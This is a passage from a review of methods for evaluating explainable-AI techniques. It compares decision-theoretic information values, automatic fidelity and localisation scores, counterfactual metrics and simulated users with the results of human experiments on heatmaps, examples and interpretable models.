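| Human-complementary | An ideal agent with the inputs, and one with only people's decisions | The same cases, plus decisions that people made without the explanation |
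| Behavioural | People with the explanation, and people without it | A randomised experiment |

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation method because it depends only on the task. If the value is small compared with the baseline, evaluators should look for another task. To compare methods, Guo and colleagues split the value into what an ideal agent could learn from the explanation alone and what the agent would still need from the inputs.

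Estimating the theoretical value is difficult when the inputs are images or text. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent that had studied a set of cases could recognise each image and know its diagnosis, which would make its performance look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar images and treating each group as one signal. They choose the grouping that gives the best performance, provided that the agent does almost as well on cases it hasn't studied. The calculated maximum then applies only to someone who sees the grouped signals, so participants in a user study who saw the original X-rays could in principle exceed it.

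To measure the human-complementary value, evaluators collect the decisions people make without the explanation and give them to the ideal agent as a signal. The agent learns how often patients were ill when the doctor chose a biopsy and how often they were ill when the doctor didn't. The difference between the agent's performance with these decisions and with the inputs is the value that people's decisions don't already capture.

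People can make many mistakes even when the human-complementary value is low. If a doctor did biopsies on exactly the wrong patients, the ideal agent could reverse every decision and always be right. The human-complementary value would be zero, even though the doctor badly needed help. A low value is therefore a reason to doubt that people are missing information, but they may still be misusing the information they have.

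People may also have information that the model lacks, such as how a patient looks in person. To check for this, evaluators give the ideal agent both the model's inputs and people's decisions. If the agent does better with both than with the inputs alone, its performance with both becomes the new maximum.

The behavioural value is the effect of the explanation on real decisions. It can be negative, or larger than the theoretical value. Suppose doctors do biopsies on everyone, for an average of 0.4, and the only available sign is the useless one with risks of 45% and 35%. An explanation that persuaded them to stop would raise the average to 0.5, a behavioural value of 0.1 on a task with a theoretical value of zero. Guo and colleagues regard such results as evidence of a badly designed task, because telling people the prior could have been enough to improve their decisions.

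Hullman's statistics blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends that developers check the theoretical and human-complementary values before they test an explanation on people. If either value is low, they can skip the experiment.

### The calculations in practice

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy task to chest X-rays and other hospital records, using blood tests for heart problems to decide which patients counted as ill. When skipping the biopsy was worth 0.5, the theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Without the inputs, nearest examples contained more information than LIME or SHAP scores, but the value of every method was far below 0.12.

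The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the decisions attributed to doctors captured almost none of the available value. The researchers derived these decisions by applying rules to radiology reports rather than recording doctors' decisions, so the figure isn't good evidence of what doctors miss. In a companion paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the text of the reports directly and found that the reports and the AI models each contained useful information that the other lacked. The behavioural value of the explanations is unknown because neither paper tested them on doctors.

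Two older user studies provided real decisions. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room to improve. Guo and colleagues estimate that heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, nearest examples by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted random words by 7, though the margins of error overlap. Random highlighting has almost no fidelity, so much of the benefit may have come from something else, such as reading the review more carefully.

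The other study, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, asked people whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that their framework would have predicted this failure, because nearly all of the explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions lacked. This conclusion seems hasty. The X-ray explanations also added little information of their own, yet Guo and colleagues still consider that task promising because an explanation might help people use the inputs. They would need a further reason to treat a low score as a sign of failure in one case and as harmless in the other.

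A third demonstration used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to judge whether a small language model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to describe. An ideal agent could learn more from the explanation alone as the number of features rose to three, which provided nearly all of the theoretical value. The behavioural value was zero with one or two features, 2 percentage points with three and 4 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the decision-makers left much of the available information unused. However, the decision-makers were copies of the language model Qwen3-14B, standing in for people, so this result can't show how useful the features would be to a human auditor.

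Guo, Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether calculated values predict outcomes. In a preregistered experiment, 421 people guessed the prices of houses and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI prediction. The researchers labeled two useful facts about each house "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people would struggle to use them. The two AI models were about equally accurate, but only one used these features. By one measure, that model could add more than twice as much information to people's own guesses (4.61 against 2.00 percentage points of error). It reduced their errors more than the other model did, as predicted, but only very slightly (6.24 points against 5.96).

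The choice of explanation made more difference. With the better-informed model, errors fell by 5.96 points with no explanation, 5.88 with ordinary SHAP scores, and 6.94 when the display also highlighted the features that had the most to add to people's own guesses. With the other model, which had less to add, the same kind of display reduced errors by only 5.31 points, below that model's average. The researchers built the gap in people's knowledge into the task, so the experiment shows that the approach can work, but not how often such gaps occur.

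### A score needs a task

In the biopsy example, two equally faithful explanations can have very different values, depending on whether their information affects the choice. A component score therefore can't determine an explanation's value unless the task is specified.

This is true even when the task is to learn about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which researchers often consider more reliable than simpler ones. Their feature scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output for a set of comparison cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as a typical neural network, people who have only these scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at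 questions such as whether raising an input would raise the output.

For example, suppose that two loan models use only an applicant's credit rating. Both give the applicant a 70% chance of approval and the comparison case a 50% chance, so the rating's feature score must be 20 points in both. A slightly higher rating would raise the chance of approval in one model but lower it in the other, where the chance has already peaked. Because the feature score is the same in both, the applicant can't tell from it whether to try to improve the rating. A question this specific is easy to answer by running the model again with slightly different ratings.

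### When nobody knows the utilities

Utilities are often unknown. Doctors may think that missing a disease is much worse in a young patient than in an old one, but few could put a number on either. Guo and colleagues argue that evaluators can instead consider a whole class of decision problems at once. When there are only two states, it's enough to check every possible threshold, the risk at which the doctor switches from one action to the other. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much in every decision problem with those states.

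In the biopsy example, the threshold equals the value of not doing a biopsy. The table below adds a new sign that rules out the disease in one in five patients and leaves the rest with a 50% risk.

| Value of no biopsy | Sign with risks of 70% and 10% | Sign with risks of 45% and 35% | Sign that clears one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

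The 70% and 10% sign is at least as good as the 45% and 35% sign at every threshold, so a hospital can safely prefer it without knowing anyone's utilities. But the sign that clears one patient in five is better than the 70% and 10% sign if a biopsy is worthwhile even at low risk. To choose between those two, the hospital has to find out roughly where its doctors' thresholds are.

Guo and colleagues also propose calculating the lowest value of the information across all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the range includes 0, this minimum is always zero, because at that threshold the doctor can do a biopsy on everyone and lose nothing, whatever the signal. For the minimum to be useful, evaluators would first have to exclude thresholds that no reasonable doctor would use.

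### Explanations for accountability

Another objection is that explanations aren't only for improving decisions. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision. It suggested that describing how different personal data would have changed the result might be appropriate, but held that merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough. An exact copy of the algorithm would have perfect fidelity, so fidelity alone doesn't meet this standard.

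Decision theory can account for part of this. The customer can challenge the refusal or accept it, and the better choice may depend on whether the assessment used wrong data. The customer might also want to correct a record or apply to another company. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) similarly defines a good explanation as one that increases the listener's expected utility. When the speaker doesn't know what choice the listener faces, the account allows for several possible decision problems, each weighted by its probability.

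Explanations that people are owed whether or not they act on them are harder to accommodate. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that when computer systems help to govern people, members of the community must be able to determine whether that power is legitimate. Guo and colleagues' estimates require past cases with known right answers, but no one has a dataset with undisputed labels for whether each exercise of power was legitimate.

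A reader of Hullman's blog post raised a related problem. In the reader's example, an AI counsellor advises a student not to study physics, accurately predicting that she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would then have made her decision worse as measured by regret, but she may have cared about more than regret. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where evaluators have specified the wrong decision problem. But she added that vague research on explanations rarely seems to explore such cases, and that researchers struggle to state clear goals even for tasks that suit this kind of analysis.

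## Experiments that compare automatic scores with human results

A score that ignores the task could still be a useful guide if explanations that score well also tend to help people. Researchers can check this by scoring explanations automatically, giving the same ones to people and comparing the results, but few do. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, and only 14 compared people's performance with automatic scores. Müller concludes that automatic scores typically disagree with the results of user studies, whether the scores measure fidelity or overlap with the areas that people consider important.

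### Computing the scores

Deletion is a version of the masking test for fidelity that scores heatmaps. A program removes pixels in steps, usually by turning them black, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important. After each step, it records the model's confidence in its original answer. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a photo shows a husky. Two heatmaps might give these results:

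| Pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Confidence with heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.49 |

Heatmap A ranked the important pixels higher. Some researchers report one minus the area (0.75 for A and 0.51 for B), so that higher is better. A related measure, insertion, starts with a blank image and adds the most important pixels first.

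Localisation scores compare a heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box, and a method's score is its share of hits. Overlap, or intersection over union, uses only the highlighted part of the heatmap, where values are above some threshold. It is the area shared by the highlighted part and the box, divided by the total area the two cover. If the box covers 10,000 pixels, the highlighted part covers 8,000 and they share 6,000, the total is 12,000 and the overlap is 0.5. Weakly supervised localisation draws a second box around the highlighted part and counts a pass if the two boxes overlap by more than 0.5.

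Counterfactuals have their own measures. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, use seven common ones:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many inputs the counterfactual changes |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes, with all inputs on the same scale |
| Closeness | The average distance from the counterfactual to the five most similar cases in the training data |
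| Diversity | How statistically independent the changed inputs are of each other |
| Oracle score | The model's probability for the new outcome, multiplied by that of a second, separately trained model |
| Trust score | The distance to the nearest cases with a different outcome, divided by the distance to the nearest cases with the new outcome |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five inputs, according to SHAP, belongs to inputs that the counterfactual changes |

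For example, a counterfactual for a triage patient might lower the oxygen level by 4 points and raise the heart rate by 14 beats per minute. It changes two features, so its sparsity is 2. If oxygen ranges from 80 to 100 and heart rate from 40 to 180, rescaling both to run from −1 to 1 makes the changes 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to a proximity of 0.6.

Most of these measures capture how small or realistic a counterfactual's change is. The trust score, despite its name, doesn't measure users' trust. The measures also don't test fidelity in the usual way. A counterfactual counts as valid only if its change alters the model's output, so every valid one is already true of the model.

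### Judging whether a classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photos correctly. About half worked with ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and the rest with photos of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photo, the classifier's label and its confidence. One group saw only these, while the other groups also saw either one of three kinds of heatmap or the three most similar training images with the same label.

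Two of the heatmaps were real explanations. GradCAM uses the network's last image-processing layer and highlights fairly broad regions. Extremal Perturbation searches for small sets of pixels that keep the classifier's confidence as high as possible. The third heatmap came from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object in a photo without using the classifier.

| What users saw besides the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
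|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap that ignored the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, participants did about as well with a heatmap that ignored the classifier as with GradCAM, and neither made much difference compared with seeing the classifier's confidence alone. If GradCAM hardly helped on average, there was little benefit for an automatic score of its heatmaps to predict.

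The averages also depend on an unusual mix of photos. A third had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and a third had mistakes that the researchers caused by altering pixels almost invisibly. A user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs. Users of the classifier-blind heatmap rejected labels more often than other users, which may have raised their score. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy for the normal mix of unaltered ImageNet photos. On that mix, all three heatmap groups beat the classifier alone by about 6 to 8 percentage points, while users with only the confidence score beat it by 4. Heatmaps seem to have helped a little in this setting, including the one with no connection to the classifier.

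The researchers tested the localisation scores by comparing each heatmap's score with how accurately people judged that photo. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for overlap, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation. For GradCAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged correctly even when the heatmap barely overlapped the object, presumably because they could see the object for themselves.

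These correlations probably understate the real link, because as few as two users saw each combination of photo and explanation. With two users, the measured accuracy for a photo can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true probability of a correct judgement averaged 80% and varied between photos with a standard deviation of 20 points, random differences between users would cause 60% of the variation in measured accuracy, and a true correlation of 0.35 would be measured as about 0.22. But even a correlation of 0.35 would account for only about 12% of the variation between photos, and correlations near zero would stay near zero after this correction.

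More seriously, the comparison covered only the 150 photos in each set that the classifier had labelled correctly. The boxes mark the true object, so they can't be used to score a heatmap for a wrong label. The correct judgement was therefore always to accept the label. The results can't show whether localisation scores predict how well people catch mistakes, the task for which an explanation could be most valuable.

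The study also can't show whether localisation scores help in choosing a method, because it correlated scores with accuracy within each of only two methods. Nearest examples, the most helpful explanation on ImageNet, have no localisation score, so a comparison based on that score would have to leave them out. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who used nearest examples averaged 76.67%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.00%.

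### Predicting what a classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six heatmap methods, which allows a rough test of whether methods that score better also work better. They recruited 1,150 participants, of whom 723 passed attention and comprehension checks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's output and a heatmap, then predicted the output for seven new images without heatmaps, so the heatmaps couldn't reveal the answer. Other participants trained without heatmaps, or with a control heatmap that didn't depend on the model.

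Their utility score compares the accuracy of people who trained with and without explanations on the same number of images, *K*:

Utility-*K* = accuracy after *K* images with explanations ÷ accuracy after *K* images without them

A score above 1 means the explanations helped. For example, in the husky task below, people who had studied five images with GradCAM predicted 77.6% of outputs correctly, while people without heatmaps predicted 55.7%. This gives a score of 1.39. The overall utility is the area under the curve of these scores across the three sessions, which is roughly their average.

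The method was tested in three scenarios. In one, a model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. In another, a model sorted leaves into two plant families using details that most people wouldn't know to look for. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out why.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
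|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control that ignored the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

*Asterisks mark a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.*

The best method depended on the task, and no method helped with the foxes. GradCAM was the most useful for finding the background bias but didn't help significantly with leaves. Saliency was among the most useful for leaves but among the least useful for the bias. Colin and colleagues suggest that GradCAM's broad regions suit a large feature like snow, while Saliency's fine detail suits the veins and edges of a leaf.

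Fidelity, measured by deletion, had a weak or negative relation with utility. In the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods were among the highest scoring on fidelity. Insertion and a third fidelity measure predicted utility no better. Fidelity also didn't explain the failure in the fox task, since the heatmaps scored about as well there as in the other tasks.

With only six methods, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the data can't rule out a moderate positive relation within any one scenario. But they make it hard to believe that the deletion score is a good way to choose a method. The outcome was a simulation task, so the experiment tests whether fidelity predicts understanding of the model, not whether it predicts better decisions.

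The control heatmap gave no clear benefit in any scenario, while several real heatmaps did. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a heatmap that ignored the classifier worked about as well as GradCAM. The difference between the tasks could explain this. People judging whether a photo shows a lorikeet mainly need to look at the bird, so any heatmap that highlights it is enough. But to discover that a model relies on snow, they need a heatmap that depends on the model. Fidelity may therefore matter a good deal for learning about a model, even though deletion scores didn't identify which real heatmaps people learned most from.

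### When the scores don't measure fidelity

A fidelity score may fail to predict human results because fidelity doesn't help people or because the score doesn't measure fidelity. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, give evidence for the second reason. They tested pixel flipping, the family of measures that includes deletion, by removing pixels at random. Random removal should do as badly as the worst possible heatmap, but at first it lowered the model's confidence faster than removing pixels in the order GradCAM ranked them.

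The likely cause is that scattered black dots make a photo unlike those the model was trained on, which can lower its confidence whether or not the missing pixels were important. Removing the pixels that GradCAM ranks highest takes out a connected patch, which disturbs the photo less. To separate the effect of scatter from that of location, Wang and Wang removed random pixels from within the area that GradCAM ranked highest. Confidence fell faster than with either GradCAM or fully random removal, so both the location of the pixels and their scatter seem to matter.

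This may explain part of Colin and colleagues' negative result. Three of the explanation methods that Wang and Wang tested consistently scored best, and all three highlight scattered pixels. One of them was the plain gradient method, which Colin and colleagues call Saliency. Colin and colleagues suggest that Saliency failed on huskies because its heatmaps looked too noisy to reveal a broad feature like the background. If scatter both raises the fidelity score and makes a heatmap harder to read, heatmaps with higher scores will tend to be less readable. The negative result would then be evidence against deletion scores more than against fidelity.

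Deletion can also give a low score to an accurate explanation if that explanation measures something other than how much each input contributes to the output. Suppose a model's output is 3*x* + *y*, where *x* is 0.1 and *y* is 2. The output is more sensitive to *x*, since adding 1 to *x* raises it by 3, compared with 1 for *y*. But *x* contributes only 0.3 to the output, while *y* contributes 2. An explanation that ranks inputs by sensitivity would correctly put *x* first but do badly on deletion, because removing *x* changes the output much less than removing *y*.

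The pointing game has a clearer problem, since it can give a faithful explanation a low score. Wang and Wang trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits. Each pixel's contribution to a linear model's output is known exactly, so an explanation that reports these contributions is faithful by construction. They then altered the model so that the top-left corner pixel always contributed most, and contributed equally to every digit's score. This changed none of the model's answers, and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanation was still exact, but its pointing-game score dropped from 100% to 0%.

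Even with these flaws, a missing correlation still counts against the scores as predictors. A developer who picks a heatmap method by its deletion score needs that score to track usefulness, whatever it measures. But the flaws do limit what researchers can conclude from a missing correlation about the value of fidelity itself.

### Rating counterfactuals

Automatic measures might work better for counterfactual explanations than for heatmaps. Liedeker and colleagues compared their seven measures with the ratings of 167 people. They chose 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each participant saw 12 and rated whether the model's answer seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The researchers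 also averaged the ratings into a combined quality score.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a significant correlation with combined quality, at 0.307. The others were all smaller than 0.1 in either direction. The separate datasets had stronger correlations, but these conflicted:

- For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations with several ratings, ranging from −0.38 to −0.64.
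- For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive correlations with several ratings, ranging from 0.37 to 0.52.
- For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

Greater diversity was therefore associated with lower scores on the answer scale for mushrooms and higher scores for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The direction of these preferences is uncertain because the scale ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the analysis didn't reverse the scale, both preferences would be the opposite, though the two datasets would still disagree.

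The researchers also used all 127 possible combinations of the seven measures to predict ratings with five types of statistical model, and tested the predictions on counterfactuals not used to fit the models. They reported the results as *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. The average *R*² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best type. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, one combination of three measures reached 0.33. Since this was the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals, it could easily be luck.

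The small samples partly explain the poor predictions. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, a model that uses seven measures can easily fit chance patterns and then fail on new cases. Liedeker and colleagues calculated that each dataset was large enough to reliably detect correlations of 0.5 or more. The study is therefore good evidence that none of these measures is a strong substitute for ratings across all three datasets, but weaker correlations could have gone undetected.

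The counterfactuals may also have been too similar. One method generated all of them, and it is designed to make small, realistic changes. Their combined quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 points on a four-point scale. Such a narrow range can hide a real relation. If a measure has a correlation of 0.6 with ratings across a wide variety of counterfactuals, and a study includes only half of the normal spread in that measure, the correlation drops to about 0.35. But narrow range can't fully account for weak relations in explanations generally, because Müller found that heatmap quality had surprisingly little effect on performance even in studies where researchers deliberately distorted the heatmaps.

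Finally, satisfaction ratings don't measure task performance, so an automatic measure that failed to predict satisfaction might still predict better decisions. Liedeker and colleagues' results bear on whether automatic measures can replace a questionnaire, which is a less demanding standard than replacing a test of decisions.

### Scores that include the task

Colin and colleagues found a measure that tracked usefulness. They reasoned that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of two kinds of fox, people still have to work out what about the ears matters. So they cut out the most highlighted patches for each class and measured how alike the patches were using LPIPS, a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity.

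The heatmaps helped less when the patches were more alike. Similarity was below 0.31 for every method on huskies and wolves, and at least 0.378 for every method on foxes. Across the published figures for all 18 combinations of method and scenario, the correlation between similarity and utility is about −0.75. Within scenarios, it is about −0.97 for huskies, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes, though each of these correlations is based on only six methods.

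Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful once similarity passes some threshold. But in their own data, Integrated Gradients still helped people significantly on leaves, where its similarity was 0.411, slightly higher than that of any method on foxes. They also proposed the similarity measure to explain results they already had, so it needs testing on new tasks. Its advantage over deletion is that it depends on which classes people have to tell apart. A developer could use it to identify tasks unsuited to heatmaps before paying for a user study.

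A more general approach is to test explanations on the task itself, but with a simulated user. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that researchers should treat explanation methods like medical tests, each useful for particular problems. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, turned this idea into a procedure called SimEvals. The evaluator specifies exactly what a participant would see and the right answer, then trains a machine-learning model on many such examples and tests it on new ones. If the model does much better with one explanation than another, that explanation contains more information useful for the task.

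Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, and the human results for it came from an earlier experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. The second was to say whether raising a particular input would raise the output. The third was to detect whether someone had filled in missing values in the training data with an average. For the last two tasks, Chen and colleagues ran their own experiments, with 20 people for each explanation. The table shows the results for simulated users with the most data. GAM is a type of model simple enough to supply its own feature scores, and Anchors produces rules.

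| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising an input | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect filled-in values | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
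| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When the simulated user did far better with one explanation than with another, people did too. LIME was much better than SHAP for judging the effect of raising an input, which fits Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that SHAP scores can't reliably answer such questions. But SHAP was much better than LIME for detecting filled-in values. A score that gives each method the same number for every task could not have predicted both results.

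Small differences in simulated users' scores didn't appear in the human results. When the task was to judge the effect of raising an input, simulated users did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though the human difference wasn't statistically significant. Chen and colleagues advise evaluators to ignore small differences and to use SimEvals only to choose which explanations to test on people. Three tasks are too few to establish how often even large differences appear in human results, and all three involve learning about a model rather than making a decision with its help. Chen and colleagues also list three earlier approaches to simulating users that researchers had checked with a user study, and only one matched the human results.

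Like Guo and colleagues' ideal agent, simulated users measure the information available, not how well people use it. With LIME, the simulated user correctly identified the effect of raising an input 92.9% of the time after four training examples. People averaged 69.4% after practising on 15 examples. Their scores varied widely because many learned how to use the explanation and others never did.

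## Experiments that compare simpler tasks and self-reports with decisions

Researchers who want more than an automatic score often use simulation tasks and questionnaires instead of testing real decisions. In experiments that also measured decisions, worse explanations sometimes scored higher on these simpler measures, and large improvements in the scores sometimes made no difference to decisions.

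### Judging the fat in a meal

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same two kinds of explanation in a simulation task and a decision task. In both tasks, people saw 24 photos of plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong a quarter of the time.

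One kind of explanation showed four other plates as examples that the AI treated as similar. The other kind listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. It was meant to work like a rule, with people reasoning from the ingredients to a conclusion about the plate. Everyone who saw explanations got examples for half of the photos and ingredient lists for the other half.

In the simulation task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content for themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 had no AI.

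| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation task** | | |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the examples, while people who made decisions themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the decision-makers caught more of the AI's errors with examples, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

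The evidence against the simulation task itself is weaker. Accuracy was tied in that task, and overall accuracy in the decision task didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. The simulation task missed only the difference in decision accuracy when the AI was wrong. That difference barely affects the average because the AI was usually right. Based on the figures in the table, about 74% of decisions were correct with examples and 73% with lists. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, examples would have led by about six percentage points.

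The experiment compared only two designs, so it can't show how often simulation tasks and decision tasks give different results. The gap on errors is based on 65 people, who each saw about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. Because the researchers compared groups doing different tasks, the results don't show whether a person who predicts the AI well also makes better decisions with its help.

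Explanations did seem useful in general. People who saw them made 74% of decisions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 46% for people with no AI.

### Mental effort and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study the explanations to do a simulation task properly, so they prefer the kind that is easier to study. Participants rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale), and 61% said the lists took more thought. In the decision task, people could ignore the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The researchers suspect that people did this more with the lists, and that an AI with demanding explanations may also have seemed more competent.

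This account fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly. The paper reports mental demand only for the simulation task, and none of its measures show whether people in the decision task read the explanations.

A small follow-up study offers some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These preferences match those from the simulation task, even though the participants were making decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations than they normally would.

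Luck is an unlikely explanation. If only 37% of people preferred examples, as in the online decision task, the chance of finding eight or more among 11 would be about 2%. But graduate students in a laboratory may differ from online workers in other ways, and no comparison group did the task in silence. The students also accepted more of the AI's errors when they saw examples, which is the opposite of the online result.

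If effort is the cause, how people interact with a system could matter as much as the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made much more accurate final decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

### A model that was easier to predict but harder to correct

Many researchers assume that making a model simple and its workings visible helps people use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and it was either clear, meaning that people could see how it calculated the price, or a black box.

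The clear two-feature model's predictions were easy to work out by hand. It added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For ordinary apartments, everyone saw the same prediction whichever version they had, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. This measured how well they could simulate the model and how closely they followed it. To see whether they could catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million because bathrooms added so much to its estimate.

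The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the American average. In the third, people estimated every price before they knew about the model, then revised their estimates. The fourth dropped the simulation question and warned half of the participants when an apartment was unusual.

The table shows differences measured in standard deviations, converted from the paper's test statistics. The column for simulating compares the clear two-feature model with the other three versions, and the column for following compares it with the eight-feature black box. The last column compares clear models with black boxes.

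| Experiment | People | Simulating the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Departing from its large mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.9 better | No significant difference | 0.2 less |
| 2. Lower prices | 750 | 1.0 better | No significant difference | 0.3 less |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference |
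| 4. No warning | 397 | Not measured | Not compared | 0.4 less |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | Not measured | Not compared | No significant difference |

The clear two-feature model made people far better at simulation, but they followed it no more closely than the black box. Following it more closely would have helped, since their own adjustments made the estimates less accurate on average. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, so it would probably have detected a large effect.

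Clear models also made people worse at correcting the large mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because a warning about the unusual apartment removed the disadvantage.

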